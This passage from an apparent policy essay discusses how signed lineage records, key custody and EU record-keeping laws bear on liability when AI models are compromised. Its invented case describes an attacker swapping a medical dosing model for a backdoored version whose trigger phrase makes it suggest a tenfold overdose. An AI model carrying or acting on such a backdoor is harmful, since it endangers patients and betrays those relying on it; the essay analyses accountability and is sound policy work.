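*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* similarly recommends that governments require documentation from developers of the most advanced models and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers, so that a vague report would count against the company that wrote it. None of the seven jurisdictions it surveyed in February 2025, including the EU and the United States, gave courts this power. The paper acknowledges that companies fear such documents could lead to more liability later, but argues that a society needs this information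 to decide whether more liability is justified.

The model leaves out some benefits of good records, such as faster withdrawal of the affected version, which could reduce L. A careful company can also use its records to prove that someone else was at fault.

### Custody and care

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key, but not how carefully the owner protected that key. If a thief signs a backdoored model with a developer's key, the signature does not show whether the developer kept the key in protected hardware or in a text file on a shared server.

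Proving care requires other evidence, such as who could use the key, what tests the developer ran and how quickly it responded to a warning. Lineage records make that evidence easier to find. In a chain of four companies, for example, they can show investigators whose key storage or test reports to examine. The distinction between custody and care matters less under strict liability, since the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. It is more likely to matter when suppliers divide the cost or when the injured person sues under ordinary negligence law.

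### Laws that require records

The AI Act requires some of the records that such disputes need. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build them to log events automatically. Providers and organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also agree in writing with component suppliers on the information and technical access they need from them. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

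According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a claimant generally can't use missing logs to have a court presume that a product was defective if only these parts of the AI Act require those logs. Other safety laws may already require logs.

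Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, and to give companies that build on it information about its capabilities and limits. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of their training data. A fine-tuner can learn from the summary roughly what data a model was trained on, but can't use it to identify which model file they downloaded.

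The AI Act's six-month minimum is also short for logs that may be needed in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable party. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A company that deletes its logs after seven months could meet the AI Act's minimum and still have no logs to show a court two years later.

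The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets security rules for products with digital elements. Manufacturers must take care when choosing third-party components, including open-source ones, and must keep a software bill of materials. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The Act does not apply to products covered by the EU's medical device rules.

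The inventory has to include at least a product's top-level dependencies. An inventory that met only this minimum could leave out indirect dependencies, which made up almost 60% of the packages in the stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured. It could also miss LiteLLM, which is often installed as a dependency of another package.

State and local AI laws in the United States have mostly addressed questions other than model provenance. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit that compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require an outside audit. A company could comply with both laws without recording which version of a base model it used.

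### A backdoored dose assistant

An invented case with four parties shows the difference good records make. A developer in the EU sells licences for a medical base model and distributes it through a hosting hub. A second company, the fine-tuner, trains the model to suggest drug doses and sells the finished assistant to a hospital, which uses it unmodified.

In March 2027 an attacker steals the developer's upload token and replaces the model on the hub with a backdoored version. The developer notices two days later, restores the original and publishes a warning. The fine-tuner, which downloaded the backdoored version during those two days, does not see the warning and sells the assistant in April. In June a patient's record happens to contain the trigger phrase, and the assistant suggests ten times the correct dose. The doctor accepts it and the patient is injured.

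Suppose first that everyone kept signed lineage records, and then that they recorded only the model's name:

| Party | What it can prove with signed lineage | What it can prove with only a model name |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It trained and signed the original file, and the backdoored file had no valid signature | The file now on the hub is clean |
| Hub | The developer's token uploaded the backdoored file, which was online for two days | The developer's account published a model with this name |
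| Fine-tuner | Its assistant came from the backdoored file, which already reacted to the trigger | It started from some version of the developer's model |
| Hospital | It ran the assistant exactly as supplied, and the assistant suggested the wrong dose | It bought an assistant with this name |

The signed records can also be evidence against the parties that kept them. The fine-tuner can prove that the backdoor came from the base model, but the same records show that it used an unsigned file and sold the assistant after the developer published a warning. The developer can prove that it did not train or sign the bad file, but the hub's records show that the attacker used the developer's token. Neither set of records shows how well the developer protected the token.

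The patient can claim compensation from the fine-tuner in both versions of the case. The fine-tuner made the finished product and chose to put the base model in it, so it is also liable for defects in the base model. A court might well treat a tenfold dose as an obvious malfunction and presume that the assistant was defective. The attacker's part in the injury would not reduce the patient's compensation.

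The patient may also have a claim against the developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer could reply that a thief, rather than the developer, put the backdoored version on the market. The patient could answer that the developer controlled the official page and could supply updates through it. The directive does not clearly settle this, but signed records would at least let the court identify the file in dispute.

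The records matter more in dividing the loss between the two companies. Suppose the fine-tuner pays the patient €1 million, and a court applying national law would assign 40% of the responsibility to the developer for losing the token. With signed lineage, the fine-tuner could recover €400,000 and would bear the other €600,000. With only a model name, it can't show that it used the backdoored file or that its own training data did not cause the problem, so it would probably bear the full €1 million. Good records would not help if the fine-tuner had agreed by contract not to seek repayment, which the directive allows when the software maker was a small enterprise at the time it released the model.

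The hub is probably the least likely to be held liable. It did not make the model, and the directive's rule for online platforms concerns sites where consumers buy from traders, so the rule is unlikely to cover a company downloading a model under licence. A claimant might still argue that the hub was a distributor. The hub could then avoid liability by identifying the developer within a month, which it can do from the account name alone.

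The hospital neither made nor changed the assistant, so it is not a manufacturer under the directive. It would be one if it had developed the assistant for its own use. The patient could also sue the hospital for negligence under national law, and the hospital's logs might show that the doctor dismissed a warning from the pharmacist.

Those logs matter to the patient too. If the hospital recorded only the final prescription, it would be hard to show that the wrong dose came from the assistant rather than the doctor. The patient might then be unable to win a claim against the fine-tuner or the developer, even if both had kept good records.
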